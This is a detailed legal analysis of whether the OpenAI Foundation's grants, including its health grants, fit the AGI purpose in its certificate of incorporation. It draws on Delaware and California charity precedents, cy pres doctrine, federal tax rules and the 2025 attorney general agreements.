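*Oberly* is less clear about small grants, but the better view is that a grant outside the purpose is unlawful whatever its size. *Denckla*, which Walsh relied on, requires a charity to use its property solely for its corporate purposes, with no exception for small sums. The threat test alone might allow a few grants unrelated to AI, since a grant to a jazz workshop cannot plausibly threaten the goals of a charity with more than $160 billion. On this view, the threat test matters most for decisions that look valid on their face. A board that moved nearly all its spending to causes only loosely related to AI could fail the test even if each grant were defensible on its own.

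Walsh's words also suggest a positive duty, because the people in control must "advance" the charity's goals as well as avoid harming them. He did not say how much spending this duty requires, or whether a charity can meet it other than through grants.

The directors would lose much of their freedom if they had a conflict of interest. Two of the Kirby directors also sat on Alleghany's board, which Walsh thought could have given them a motive to favour Alleghany. In such a case, the directors must prove in court that both the price and the process were entirely fair, unless independent directors have approved the deal. Even then, the court would examine the approval more closely for a charity than for a business, but the attorney general would have to prove the case.

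Conflicts of interest matter because the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap almost completely. An ordinary grant to an Alzheimer's laboratory raises no obvious conflict. But if the Foundation paid charities to buy OpenAI's products, the company would benefit from the grant, and the directors could find it hard to rely on the business judgment rule. Zico Kolter is the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board, so a committee of independent directors would have only one member.

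Delaware judges have since rejected a claim that another charity's board had breached its duties. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a law firm's summary, describes a 2014 ruling that the Sudan Relief Fund's board had validly removed a director. The Delaware Supreme Court (2015) affirmed the ruling. Like *Oberly*, the case was about who should sit on the board. Neither decision shows how a Delaware judge would treat honest, independent directors who gave money to the wrong cause.

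### California: Holt and Queen of Angels

California's courts have dealt with charities that wanted to change what they did. In 1961 the trustees of the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, in Los Angeles, decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. Osteopathy emphasises the muscles and skeleton, and treatment by manipulating the body. The college had taught it since 1914 and raised money on that basis. Three of the 26 trustees sued the others to stop the change.

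California's attorney general concluded that the change would not harm the public interest and declined to side with the trustees. A trial judge dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), Justice Traynor reversed that decision and called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect". He wrote that a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, and that using them in the public interest is not enough. He also held that the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply to charitable corporations.

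The majority of trustees had some support in the college's articles of incorporation (California's name for a certificate of incorporation), which described an osteopathic college that would teach "all branches of learning" relating to health. Traynor agreed that this allowed some conventional medicine. But if the complaint was accurate, the college could teach it only as far as it was useful in training osteopaths. A trial would have to decide, as a question of fact, whether the new curriculum would shift the emphasis too far toward conventional medicine.

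The ruling was preliminary. Traynor assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not find that the trustees had breached their duties. He also left aside cy pres, a court's power to redirect charitable assets to a similar purpose.

*Holt* rules out the simplest defence of the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, that curing disease is good for humanity. The directors would have to connect each grant to AGI, or to the technology and benefits that the clause mentions. Traynor's treatment of the curriculum also suggests that a broad phrase attached to a specific purpose covers only what helps to achieve that purpose. So a public dataset for training medical AI models is easier to justify than a trial of an old vaccine, because the dataset can contribute to what AI does for people. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's clause expressly permits support for AI's "associated benefits"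 and the college's articles had no similar extension.

*Queen of Angels* concerned a charity that wanted to earn money from its main activity and spend it on other good works. Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation in Los Angeles, had run a hospital since 1927. In 1971 its board agreed to lease the building to a commercial operator, W.D.C. Services, for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The corporation planned to use much of the rent for free clinics in poor parts of the city.

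In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the attorney general objected that the corporation would abandon its main purpose by leasing out its hospital and running free clinics instead. The trial judge approved the lease, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1977. Presiding Justice Kaus accepted that free clinics were a worthy use of charitable money and that the corporation could spend some of its assets on them. But he held that it could not stop performing "the primary purpose for which it was organized", which was to operate a hospital.

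Kaus found that purpose by reading the articles as a whole. The corporation argued that the aims they listed, which included medical treatment in general and "acts of Christian charity", were broad enough to cover clinics. Kaus agreed, but thought that the other aims depended on having a hospital. The corporation's name included the word "hospital", and the articles never mentioned clinics. They directed hospital revenue towards improving the hospital or expanding the corporation's charitable, religious and educational work. A general clause at the end, allowing anything useful to the corporation's purposes, could not add to the specific aims listed before it.

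Kaus then considered the corporation's conduct. It had operated a hospital continuously for more than 40 years, and its existing clinic was inside the hospital building. It had told state, county and federal tax authorities that it ran a hospital, and had asked the public for donations on that basis. Kaus thought these statements bound it further to its primary purpose.

The board had also agreed to pay retirement money to members of the order of nuns that ran the hospital. The order had claimed $16 million for past services, and the corporation settled by promising $200 a month for every sister over 70, whether or not she had worked there. The trial judge found that the claim, though honest, had no reasonable basis, and that paying it would divert charitable assets. The Court of Appeal agreed.

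The reasoning in *Queen of Angels* helps both sides in the argument over OpenAI. It supports spending on secondary aims named in the founding document, such as those OpenAI's certificate lists after the words "may also". The directors could fund these as long as the Foundation continued to pursue its main purpose, and Kaus did not set a maximum share of spending for them. But he did not permit spending that falls entirely outside the articles, so the case does not support a grant that fits neither sentence of OpenAI's clause.

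The limit on abandoning a primary purpose is harder to apply to OpenAI than to a hospital charity, because a judge can easily tell whether a charity still operates a hospital. Ensuring that AGI benefits everyone is an outcome, and a charity could pursue it through research, grants or control of a company. The Foundation would say that it does so every day by controlling OpenAI Group. Critics could reply that the hospital corporation also left its main activity to a business and spent the income on other things. The Foundation has the stronger position because it appoints the company's directors, whereas the hospital corporation would have been a landlord for at least 25 years. Its position would weaken if it turned out to have little control over the company in practice.

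OpenAI's old mission statements also matter more because Kaus used tax filings. The statements cannot amend the certificate, but a California court could use years of filings about building safe AI and sharing it widely as evidence of OpenAI's primary purpose. The same is true of the answer Public Citizen quoted from the 2017 registration form, which was a formal statement to a California regulator.

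OpenAI's conduct also supports the AI-linked reading. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists a study of basic income, research on economic impacts and an education programme among the nonprofit's work since its founding. These projects went well beyond making models safe. The return also mentions grants for research on AI safety and alignment, but it doesn't list any medical grants. The nearest example is a partnership between OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory on using AI safely in biological research.

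### Which state's law applies

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco. American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, meaning relations among the corporation, its directors and its members. Delaware law would therefore determine what the certificate means, what the directors owe the charity and how much freedom they have, and *Oberly* would be the main authority.

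California can also supervise the Foundation, because its statute on charities covers charitable corporations from other states that do business or hold property in California. OpenAI registered under that statute in 2017. The state's attorney general can therefore investigate the Foundation and go to court over its assets. But the power to sue does not settle which state's rules the judge should apply.

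Whether spending outside the purpose counts as an internal affair of the corporation is disputed. It can be seen as a breach of the directors' duties to the corporation, which would favor applying Delaware law, or as a misuse of property that belongs, in a sense, to the public of the state where the charity operates. In *Queen of Angels*, Kaus quoted an earlier ruling that a charitable corporation's statement of its purposes places all its assets under a charitable trust, even if donors don't specify a purpose for their gifts. If California law attaches that trust to assets held in California, the place of incorporation matters less.

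The precedents do not settle whether Delaware or California law applies. The charities in *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* were both California corporations, and the judges discussed statutes written with such corporations in mind. Walsh's respect for a founder's choice of legal form supports applying Delaware law, since OpenAI's founders chose a Delaware corporation when they could have set up a California one or a trust. But their original certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its purposes, and the ruling that Kaus quoted uses the same two words in discussing a California tax exemption. The drafters were probably trying to satisfy California's requirements as well as Delaware's, which makes it harder to argue that they wanted to avoid California law.

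In 2025, nonprofits and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, arguing that a charitable trust binds OpenAI's assets. Their petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, also addressed the attorney general's jurisdiction over OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and the legal framework in which it operates. California and Delaware then took part in approving OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's concessions are set out in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general and a separate statement of no objection from Delaware's, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026).

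Delaware and California courts would both forbid a grant clearly outside the charity's purpose, Delaware as ultra vires and California as a diversion of charitable assets. The choice of law matters more for doubtful grants. A California judge would look more readily at tax filings, fundraising and past conduct, and might supervise the board more strictly. A Delaware judge would concentrate on the certificate of incorporation and would leave more to the directors once its text allowed a grant.

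The Restatement was meant to reduce differences of this kind. According to its introductory note, quoted in Jenkins Law Library's *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, it sets out one law for charities "to the extent possible", whether they are trusts or corporations. A judge could use it to apply the same rules to both, but Delaware's lower courts must follow *Oberly* until the state's Supreme Court overrules it.

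### Why federal tax law adds little

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts charities from income tax, defines "charitable" broadly. The definition includes relief of the poor, the advancement of education, science or religion, and the promotion of social welfare, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Purpose Statement*. Alzheimer's research, legal aid and a public archive of jazz concerts could all qualify. A charity that moved from one of these causes to another could break state law without violating the tax code.

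The IRS requires a charity to disclose on its annual return whether it has started or stopped any significant programmes, and to describe them. Federal law is stricter about who benefits than about which cause the money serves. A charity may not be run for the private gain of insiders, so the law could constrain a grant that was really a way of selling OpenAI's products, while leaving the directors free to choose between funding AI safety and cancer work.

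Tax law also divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company, and a public charity usually has broader support. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. The IRS classed it as one in 2016. Its 2024 tax return, which Sam Altman signed after the restructuring, still reports that it is not a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also describes it as a public charity.

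Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Some commentators suspected that the restructuring had turned it into a private foundation. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the nonprofit received almost no contributions in 2024, down from about $5 million the year before. But the usual test of public support covers five years, so one year of low contributions does not decide the foundation's status. Charities report on their status every year, and the foundation's could change.

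Whether the Foundation is classified as a private foundation or a public charity affects how much it must give away. Private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, while public charities have no such minimum. Five percent of the holdings that EconoTimes reported for the end of 2025 would be more than $8 billion. By comparison, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months.

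The classification also helps the Foundation keep control of OpenAI Group. Private foundations pay a special tax if they own too much of one business. This rule forced the Kirby foundation to give up its Alleghany shares, because it could hold no more than 2% of the company while the foundation's directors owned large blocks themselves. Congress wanted to discourage people from using foundations to control companies, as Walsh explained in *Oberly*. If the IRS reclassified the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation, its 26% stake in OpenAI Group and its power to appoint the company's directors would immediately create a tax problem.

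Even then, the 5% rule would set an amount and leave the choice of cause to the directors. A private foundation could meet it entirely with grants for malaria nets, if its founding document allowed them. The duty to stay within the stated purpose comes from state law. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that state and federal regulators, with depleted budgets, would find it hard to intervene effectively.

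## Could the board change the purpose, and when would a court allow it?

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation can open the charity to new causes by amending the purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation, or by asking a court to redirect its assets under the doctrine of cy pres. Amending the clause is easy, but the new wording may not apply to property the charity already owns. A cy pres order does apply to that property, but judges grant one only when the original purpose has failed or nearly failed.

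### Amending the certificate

Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, allows a corporation to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. In a corporation without shareholders, the board passes a resolution that states the amendment and declares it advisable. If a majority of all the directors vote for the amendment, the corporation files it with the state. The new clause must be one that an original certificate could lawfully have contained, but it need not resemble the old one. Section 242 does not require approval from a judge or the attorney general. Under section 242 alone, a charity for AI could change its purpose to cancer research.

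A certificate may also give a charity's members a vote on amendments, which limits the board's power when the members are numerous and independent. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave the members such a vote but made the directors the only members. The 2015 certificate, however, provided that the corporation would have no members. The inconsistency makes little difference, because Delaware's rule for a nonstock corporation without members also requires only a majority of the directors. The bylaws did prevent the board from delegating an amendment to a committee.

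The directors would still owe the charity the duties described in *Oberly*, including the duty to advance its goals. Walsh did not consider what happens when directors vote to replace those goals. A modest clarification would probably be safe, but a vote to abandon AGI for medicine would be hard to reconcile with the duty to advance the original purpose. The 2025 agreements also require notice to the attorneys general, so the board could no longer make such a change quietly.

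### Which purpose governs the older assets?

An amendment changes what a corporation may do with property it receives afterwards, but lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to property the corporation already had.

California's precedents favour the purpose a charity declared when it received its assets over one adopted later. The 2025 *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* quotes *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a charity's acceptance of assets creates "a charitable trust for the declared corporate purposes". This has the same effect as a donor expressly limiting the gift. On this view, as *Holt* also suggests, the charity must keep using the assets for the original purpose. Otherwise it could raise funds for one cause and then vote to spend them on another.

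Delaware's approach is more favourable to the board because, under *Denckla*, outright gifts are subject only to the corporation's purposes. If the certificate defines those purposes and the directors may amend it, the amended purposes arguably govern everything the corporation owns.

OpenAI's certificate weakens that argument because it "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to the purposes in Article Third. The Foundation could argue that this means Article Third including any later amendments, since the drafters knew that Delaware permits them. But a dedication that the directors could undo by majority vote would not be irrevocable in any ordinary sense. A donor who read the certificate in 2016 would have had good reason to rely on that word.

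OpenAI raised its early donations under the 2015 clause, which was about funding AI technology, and adopted the present purpose clause only in April 2020. Elon Musk gave $44 million or $45 million over the first five years, according to the petition, and the nonprofit received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. It used its resources to hire scientists and build systems such as GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In March 2019, thirteen months before it adopted the present clause, it set up its for-profit arm and moved most of its staff and technology there in return for a financial stake.

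The nonprofit therefore acquired its original stake in the business while the 2015 clause was still in force. In October 2025 it exchanged its interests for the shares that now make up nearly all its wealth. Under trust law, a trust over property normally carries over to whatever replaces that property, because otherwise a trustee could end the trust by selling what it held. If the 2015 purpose attached to the early donations, there is a serious argument that it also attaches to the shares.

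The petitioners argued that OpenAI broke the law by using the older donations, or products developed with them, for the new mission. They acknowledged that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI, but said OpenAI had dropped its open-source commitment to benefit investors. Their main authority for their claim about the donations, *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), is weak. The passage they quoted forbids a charity to divert its assets "to any purpose other than charitable purposes", which rules out private use but doesn't stop a charity from moving money between two charitable purposes. *Pioneer Society* supports the petitioners better on that point.

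In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's charitable assets were principally its equity interests in the for-profit business. They wrote that the nonprofit had never diverted those interests to private or non-charitable ends, and that the petitioners did not claim it had. They said it had not given away the technology it transferred in 2019, because it received in exchange a stake with a capped return, at a price based on an independent valuation. This was in addition to its right to any profits left after investors and employees reached their caps. The lawyers also argued that the petition's precedents were different because they involved telemarketers who raised money under false pretences and charities accused of handing assets to their own members.

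If the valuation was sound, this is a good answer to the charge that insiders took charitable property. The petitioners doubted that the terms were fair, because the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money before the nonprofit received the excess. But a fair price doesn't determine which charitable purpose governs the proceeds. A charity set up to help dogs that sold its shelter at full value would still have to spend the money on helping dogs. OpenAI's argument also helps its critics on this point, because it identifies the equity as the charitable asset, and the nonprofit first acquired that equity under the old clause.

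Growth in the value of trust property ordinarily belongs to the trust, however large the growth is and whoever caused it. The Foundation could fairly reply that early donations explain very little of its present wealth, and that most of it came from later work and billions of dollars of investors' money, but this would not ordinarily remove the growth from the trust.

For many grants, the two clauses lead to the same result. Open datasets for testing AI predictions about drugs and research on the safety of AI models both fit the 2015 purpose of funding AI technology as well as the AI-linked reading of the 2020 clause. A conventional trial of an old vaccine fits neither very well.

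The difference between the 2015 and 2020 clauses matters most for the Foundation's programme on jobs. The 2020 clause permits support for related economic research and initiatives, but the 2015 clause contains nothing similar. If the older purpose still governs the shares, work on the economy is more open to legal challenge than laboratory research on Alzheimer's disease that develops new AI models.

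The same problem would arise if the directors later added human health to the purpose clause. A California judge who followed *Pioneer Society* would apply the new wording to money the Foundation received after the amendment, and the old wording to the shares it already held. Almost all of its wealth would therefore stay under the old wording. A Delaware judge might apply the new wording to all the Foundation's assets, unless the directors breached their duties by making the change.

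### What a court requires before it redirects assets

Cy pres is short for a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes the traditional rule from the American Law Institute's 1959 restatement of trust law. The rule covers property given in trust for a particular charitable purpose. If that purpose is or becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out, and the giver also showed a more general intention to devote the property to charity, the court applies the property to another purpose within that general intention.

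OpenAI could probably show a general charitable intention from the broad wording on leftover assets in its original certificate. Beryl Buck, the donor in the case Dale studied, had a similar provision in her will, and Dale treats it as clear evidence of such an intention even though a lawyer added it to secure a tax deduction. Such wording doesn't help to prove that the purpose has failed, because it only covers what should happen if it does.

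The dispute would therefore be about impracticability, which judges have found hard to define. Tait (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2018) quotes the Iowa Supreme Court's remark that many people believe "no precise definition of the standard exists". She also cites a trial judge in Washington, D.C., who could find no local case that defined the term. This vagueness gives judges some freedom in hard cases, but California has narrowed that freedom. *Estate of Mabury* (1976), as cited in *Estate of Puckett*, requires the impossibility or impracticality to be permanent, so a temporary shortage of good projects would not be enough.

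Delaware's statute is stricter still. Section 3541 originally covered charitable purposes that had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment", in the words of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*. The legislature has since removed that test. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's trust and corporate cases, may act only if the purpose has become unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust no longer serves any charitable purpose. Even then, the court must follow any instructions the trust document gives for that event.

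A Delaware judge refused to redirect money from a trust even though it had far more than it needed (Laster 2013, *In re Latimer Trust*). In 1924 Mary Latimer set aside $5,000 for the care of two burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the fund held about $500,000, and the trustee had spent $13,070.50 on the lots in the previous ten years. The cemetery, which had more than 22,000 graves and was running a deficit, asked for 3% of the fund each year, or about $15,000. Laster compared the request to asking the court to act as "an equitable Robin Hood" and wrote that the petitioners' real complaint was that the trust did not serve the purpose they preferred.

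The burial trust was private, not charitable, so Laster's remarks about charities are not binding, but his comparison of statutes is still useful. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, allows cy pres when a charitable purpose becomes "wasteful", and Delaware's legislature omitted that ground. Laster was unsure whether judges could still use the older, broader common-law version of cy pres. The 2023 statute includes a sentence that was not in the text he quoted. It forbids changes to a trust's purpose except through section 3541 and one other section, "notwithstanding" any other law, which appears to rule out the common-law version.

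Section 3541 mentions trusts but not corporations. A charitable corporation can still act as trustee of particular funds, as the Medical Center of Delaware did in *In re Estate of du Pont* (Allen, 1994). The hospital asked the court to apply cy pres to money it held under Eugene du Pont's will, and the attorney general opposed the request. The OpenAI Foundation's shares did not come from a will, so a lawyer would first have to show that a trust covers them.

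In Delaware, the directors of a charitable corporation can vote to change its purpose, but a charitable trust can hardly ever change its purpose. Walsh reasoned in *Oberly* that founders choose a legal form and accept its rules, which helps explain the difference. The difference also gives the Foundation a reason to present itself as a corporation that owns its assets outright, and gives its critics a reason to argue that a trust covers those assets.

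A related doctrine, equitable deviation, lets a court change how a purpose is carried out without changing the purpose itself. As Laster described it, a court may release a trustee from a literal term when compliance is impossible or illegal, or when circumstances the donor did not foresee mean that compliance would defeat or substantially impair the purpose.

If publishing a powerful model would help people make weapons, a judge could use deviation to excuse OpenAI from its old commitment to open-source its technology, treating publication as a means of benefiting the public. (The commitment applied only "when applicable", so OpenAI might not have needed a court's help.) Deviation could also help if, for example, a donor had required OpenAI to use a kind of computer that no one makes any more. It would not authorise the Foundation to fund cancer care in place of work on AGI, because that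 would be a different end.

### The Buck Trust

One test of the limits of cy pres was a California dispute over whether a charity could move its money to places where it would do more good. Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". Her main asset was stock in Belridge Oil, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. Shell bought the company in 1979, which made the stock worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had grown to about $450 million.

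Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that served Marin and four other counties, distributed the trust's income. It was soon granting far more in Marin than in the other four counties combined, according to its account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, and groups outside Marin pressed it to share the money. The foundation had known when it accepted the trust that the shares had risen in value.

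The foundation's rules gave it a "variance power", which let it change the purpose of a gift without going to court, but only if its distribution committee voted unanimously. In January 1984 the committee voted four to two for change, with one abstention. The majority then asked a court to apply cy pres.

The foundation wanted to spend an unspecified share of the trust's income in the other four counties after a three-year transition. It argued that the trust's size, Marin's wealth and the greater needs elsewhere made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that it had met every need in Marin, or that spending the money there was impossible or illegal. Marin County, the state's attorney general and the trust's other trustees opposed the petition. The attorney general's office had earlier raised the possibility that Marin would run out of charitable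 needs, and most observers thought the office had changed sides.

The foundation's own records weakened its case. In January 1983 its director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the available income, and that he expected this to continue for at least five years. A consultant had reported that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

The trial opened in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in the other counties but allowed evidence that spending in Marin was inefficient. The foundation's staff therefore had to criticise grants they had praised. Marin charities called the list of inefficient grants a "hit list", and several became much more determined opponents. In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation dropped its petition and resigned as trustee. The settlement gave it more than $6 million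 for legal fees and transition costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*.

A group of 46 objectors who were not part of the settlement still wanted the change, so Thompson had to decide the legal question. On 15 August 1986 he ruled that cy pres did not apply. He held that inefficiency was not the same as impracticability, and that the money could not be moved just because it could achieve more elsewhere. He also found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth.

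Scholars disagreed about the result. John Simon of Yale University, whom Dale quotes, said that most foundations give more broadly the wealthier they are. Buck had left a gift of ordinary size to one county, and the rise in the shares after her death turned it into a fortune she had never seen. Simon thought it reasonable to ask whether she would have wanted to share the unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours. Dale accepted that the law was against the foundation but criticised its legal strategy. Its lawyers needed a higher court to broaden the law, and the exclusion of their evidence gave them good grounds for appeal, yet nobody appealed. The decision is therefore a trial judge's ruling and binds no other court.

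Dissatisfaction with the case helped persuade reformers to add waste as a ground for cy pres, first in the Uniform Trust Code in 2000 and then in a new restatement of trust law in 2003. This ground applies only when funds far exceed what the purpose needs. Under the restatement's commentary, a merely better use of the money is not enough.

The ruling weakens one common defence of the Foundation's health grants. Even if the directors could prove that a million dollars for cheap medicines would save more lives than a million dollars for AI safety research, that would be a good reason to fund medicine only if medicine also fell within the purpose. Under the same rule, critics cannot show that a health grant is unlawful merely by proving that safety work matters more.

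Simon's argument about surprise is also weaker for OpenAI than it was for Buck. In a 2019 announcement quoted in the petition, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, and that the excess would belong to the nonprofit. It adopted a purpose centred on AGI in 2020. The drafters may not have pictured a grantmaker of this size, but a judge would find it hard to believe that they had not imagined great wealth.

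The later use of the money is more encouraging for the Foundation. As Dale noted, Buck's will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin but did not require the benefits to stay there. The trust was producing at least $30 million a year, and Thompson considered 21 proposals for major projects that might benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. One of those he chose was a research centre on ageing. A new local body took over the trust in 1987, and more than $1 billion from the Bucks' gift has since gone to people in need, according to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*. The trust's money could do a great deal for the wider world without any change of purpose, because the projects satisfied its terms.

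The San Francisco Foundation, which had good reason to know how seriously California's courts take charitable purposes, later published the 2025 petition that asked California to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

### The health conversions of the 1990s

When nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, shareholders had no right to the value the charities had built up, so someone had to decide which cause should receive it. The petitioners wrote that California's regulators demanded independent foundations, funded on the basis of a full and fair valuation of the charitable assets.

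Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, is the best-known example. It moved its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and in 1996 the value of its charitable assets went to two new foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Unlike Blue Cross, the foundations don't sell insurance, but they still work on health. OpenAI's letter describes the Endowment as working to expand access to health and wellness in underserved communities.

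The conversion foundations fund health because the original charities did. The same approach would keep OpenAI's money in work on AI and its effects, and would not support a move into medicine in general. The petitioners reasoned the same way when they asked the attorney general to transfer OpenAI's assets to independent nonprofits that would advance "the charitable purposes forsaken by OpenAI".

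OpenAI convened a commission in 2025 to advise on its charitable work. Daniel Zingale, who convened the commission for OpenAI, had been a senior vice president at the Endowment, and Robert Ross, a member, had been the Endowment's chief executive. They knew how to run a large foundation that grew out of a business, but their experience in health and community work does not affect what OpenAI's certificate permits.

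OpenAI rejected the comparison with the health conversions. It said the nonprofit was not converting and would keep control of the business, and that the earlier cases relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI. It cited section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility.

OpenAI was right about control, and the final restructuring strengthened that argument. The Foundation can still pursue its purpose through OpenAI Group, whereas a health insurer that gives up its insurance business needs a new activity. OpenAI's argument about the statute is narrower. OpenAI doesn't run a health facility, so section 5914 doesn't apply to it, but the petitioners also relied on the attorney general's broader power to supervise charitable assets, which isn't limited to health care. The wording of section 5914 also fits a hospital better than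 an insurer such as Blue Cross, so the section can't explain all the conversions.

Both of OpenAI's arguments also make it harder to defend its health grants by citing the conversions. If no conversion took place, no regulator has had to choose a new cause for the money, and the old purpose still applies.

### Does the Foundation need cy pres at all?

The Foundation defends its health grants as part of its existing purpose. Trefethen, for example, linked Alzheimer's research to the AGI mission. If that reading is correct, the directors do not need a court to change the purpose, just as Judge Thompson could direct money to a research centre on ageing without changing Buck's purpose. If it is wrong, a court would not use cy pres to allow the grants, because the purpose can still be achieved. Companies are still building more capable AI, and many people are working to make it safe and widely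 useful.

The directors might argue that the Foundation has become too rich for a narrow purpose. On the safety reading, they could say that there are too few good researchers and projects to absorb more than $160 billion. A judge would at least have to consider this argument in a state that recognises waste as a ground for cy pres. Delaware's statute does not include that ground, and California requires the impracticality to be permanent. The argument also lacks evidence so far. The Foundation gave away about 0.02% of its holdings in 2025, so it can hardly show that it has run out of suitable projects, and no payout rule forces it to spend faster than the field can grow.

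A court might allow a change if the purpose became permanently unattainable, for example because governments banned AGI everywhere and enforced the ban. Even then, the court would look for the closest purpose that could still be achieved, and would probably consider the safety and benefits of existing AI systems before medical research unrelated to AI.

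## What did the 2025 attorney general agreements add?

In the 2025 agreements, the OpenAI Foundation promised California's attorney general that it would follow its own certificate of incorporation, and it accepted that a San Francisco court may hear disputes about that promise. These commitments are the agreements' main effect on the Foundation's spending. The agreements did not change its purpose or specify which grants fall within that purpose. Most of the other terms concern the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group PBC.

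California's agreement is a memorandum of understanding between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's is a Statement of No Objection, which Kathy Jennings issued the next day. Both offices agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the restructuring, but neither formally approved it. Jennings hired a New York law firm and the financial adviser Moelis to help with her review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Her spokesman told the paper that the state does not often intervene at this level, and that it usually does so in cases involving nonprofit hospitals.

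### The clauses that bear on spending

The most important provision for grants is paragraph 6 of the memorandum published by the California Attorney General, which requires the board to make the nonprofit "carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation". The directors already had this duty, since a grant outside the purpose is beyond the corporation's powers (ultra vires) under Delaware law. But such a grant would now also break an agreement with California. Attorney General Bonta or a successor could sue on the agreement without first arguing about how far California's charity law reaches a Delaware corporation.

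The same paragraph states that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers declined to discuss the scope of Bonta's authority or the choice between California and Delaware law. Five months later, OpenAI signed a document naming it as a charity covered by California's supervision statute. The Foundation would now find it hard to deny that California may supervise its assets.

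The memorandum does not settle which state's rules apply to those assets. It mentions charitable trusts only where it describes the general powers of the attorney general, and it defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. Aguilar and Bracy, who lead two nonprofits in a coalition critical of OpenAI, therefore go too far when they write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that Bonta's consent depended on the Foundation operating under California charitable trust law.

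Under paragraph 5, the directors owe those duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". This is close to the special duty to advance a charity's goals that Walsh described in *Oberly*. Paragraph 5 doesn't help determine how closely a grant must be connected to AGI. Not For Private Gain, whose 2025 open letter came near to the safety reading, wrote in September 2026 that the Foundation's work on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities all aligns with this duty. Its main complaint about the grants was that the Foundation was making them too slowly.

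Paragraph 6 refers to the certificate without fixing a date, so if the board lawfully amended the purpose clause, the promise would presumably apply to the new wording. Paragraph 3 does fix a date, providing that the nonprofit's mission, as its certificate then stated it, "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". This assured California that the restructuring itself would not replace the AGI mission, but not that the board would never amend the clause. The Delaware Department of Justice summarised its own version as keeping the mission in place "after the recapitalization", which sounds more lasting but also sets no period.

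Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The statement notes that the Charter's commitments are not in the company's certificate, and argues that they would have to be there to bind the company legally. The Charter can still help a judge interpret the Foundation's purpose, because the company and the Foundation must have identical missions. Its principles include broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety, so it gives some support to funding both.

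Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation, for free, the staff, research, AI models and other tools that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could, for example, ask OpenAI's engineers to help an Alzheimer's laboratory train a model, or to help the safety committee examine one. This makes it easier to give a health programme a real connection to AI. Because the tools are free, it is also harder for the Foundation to justify spending its own money on OpenAI's products.

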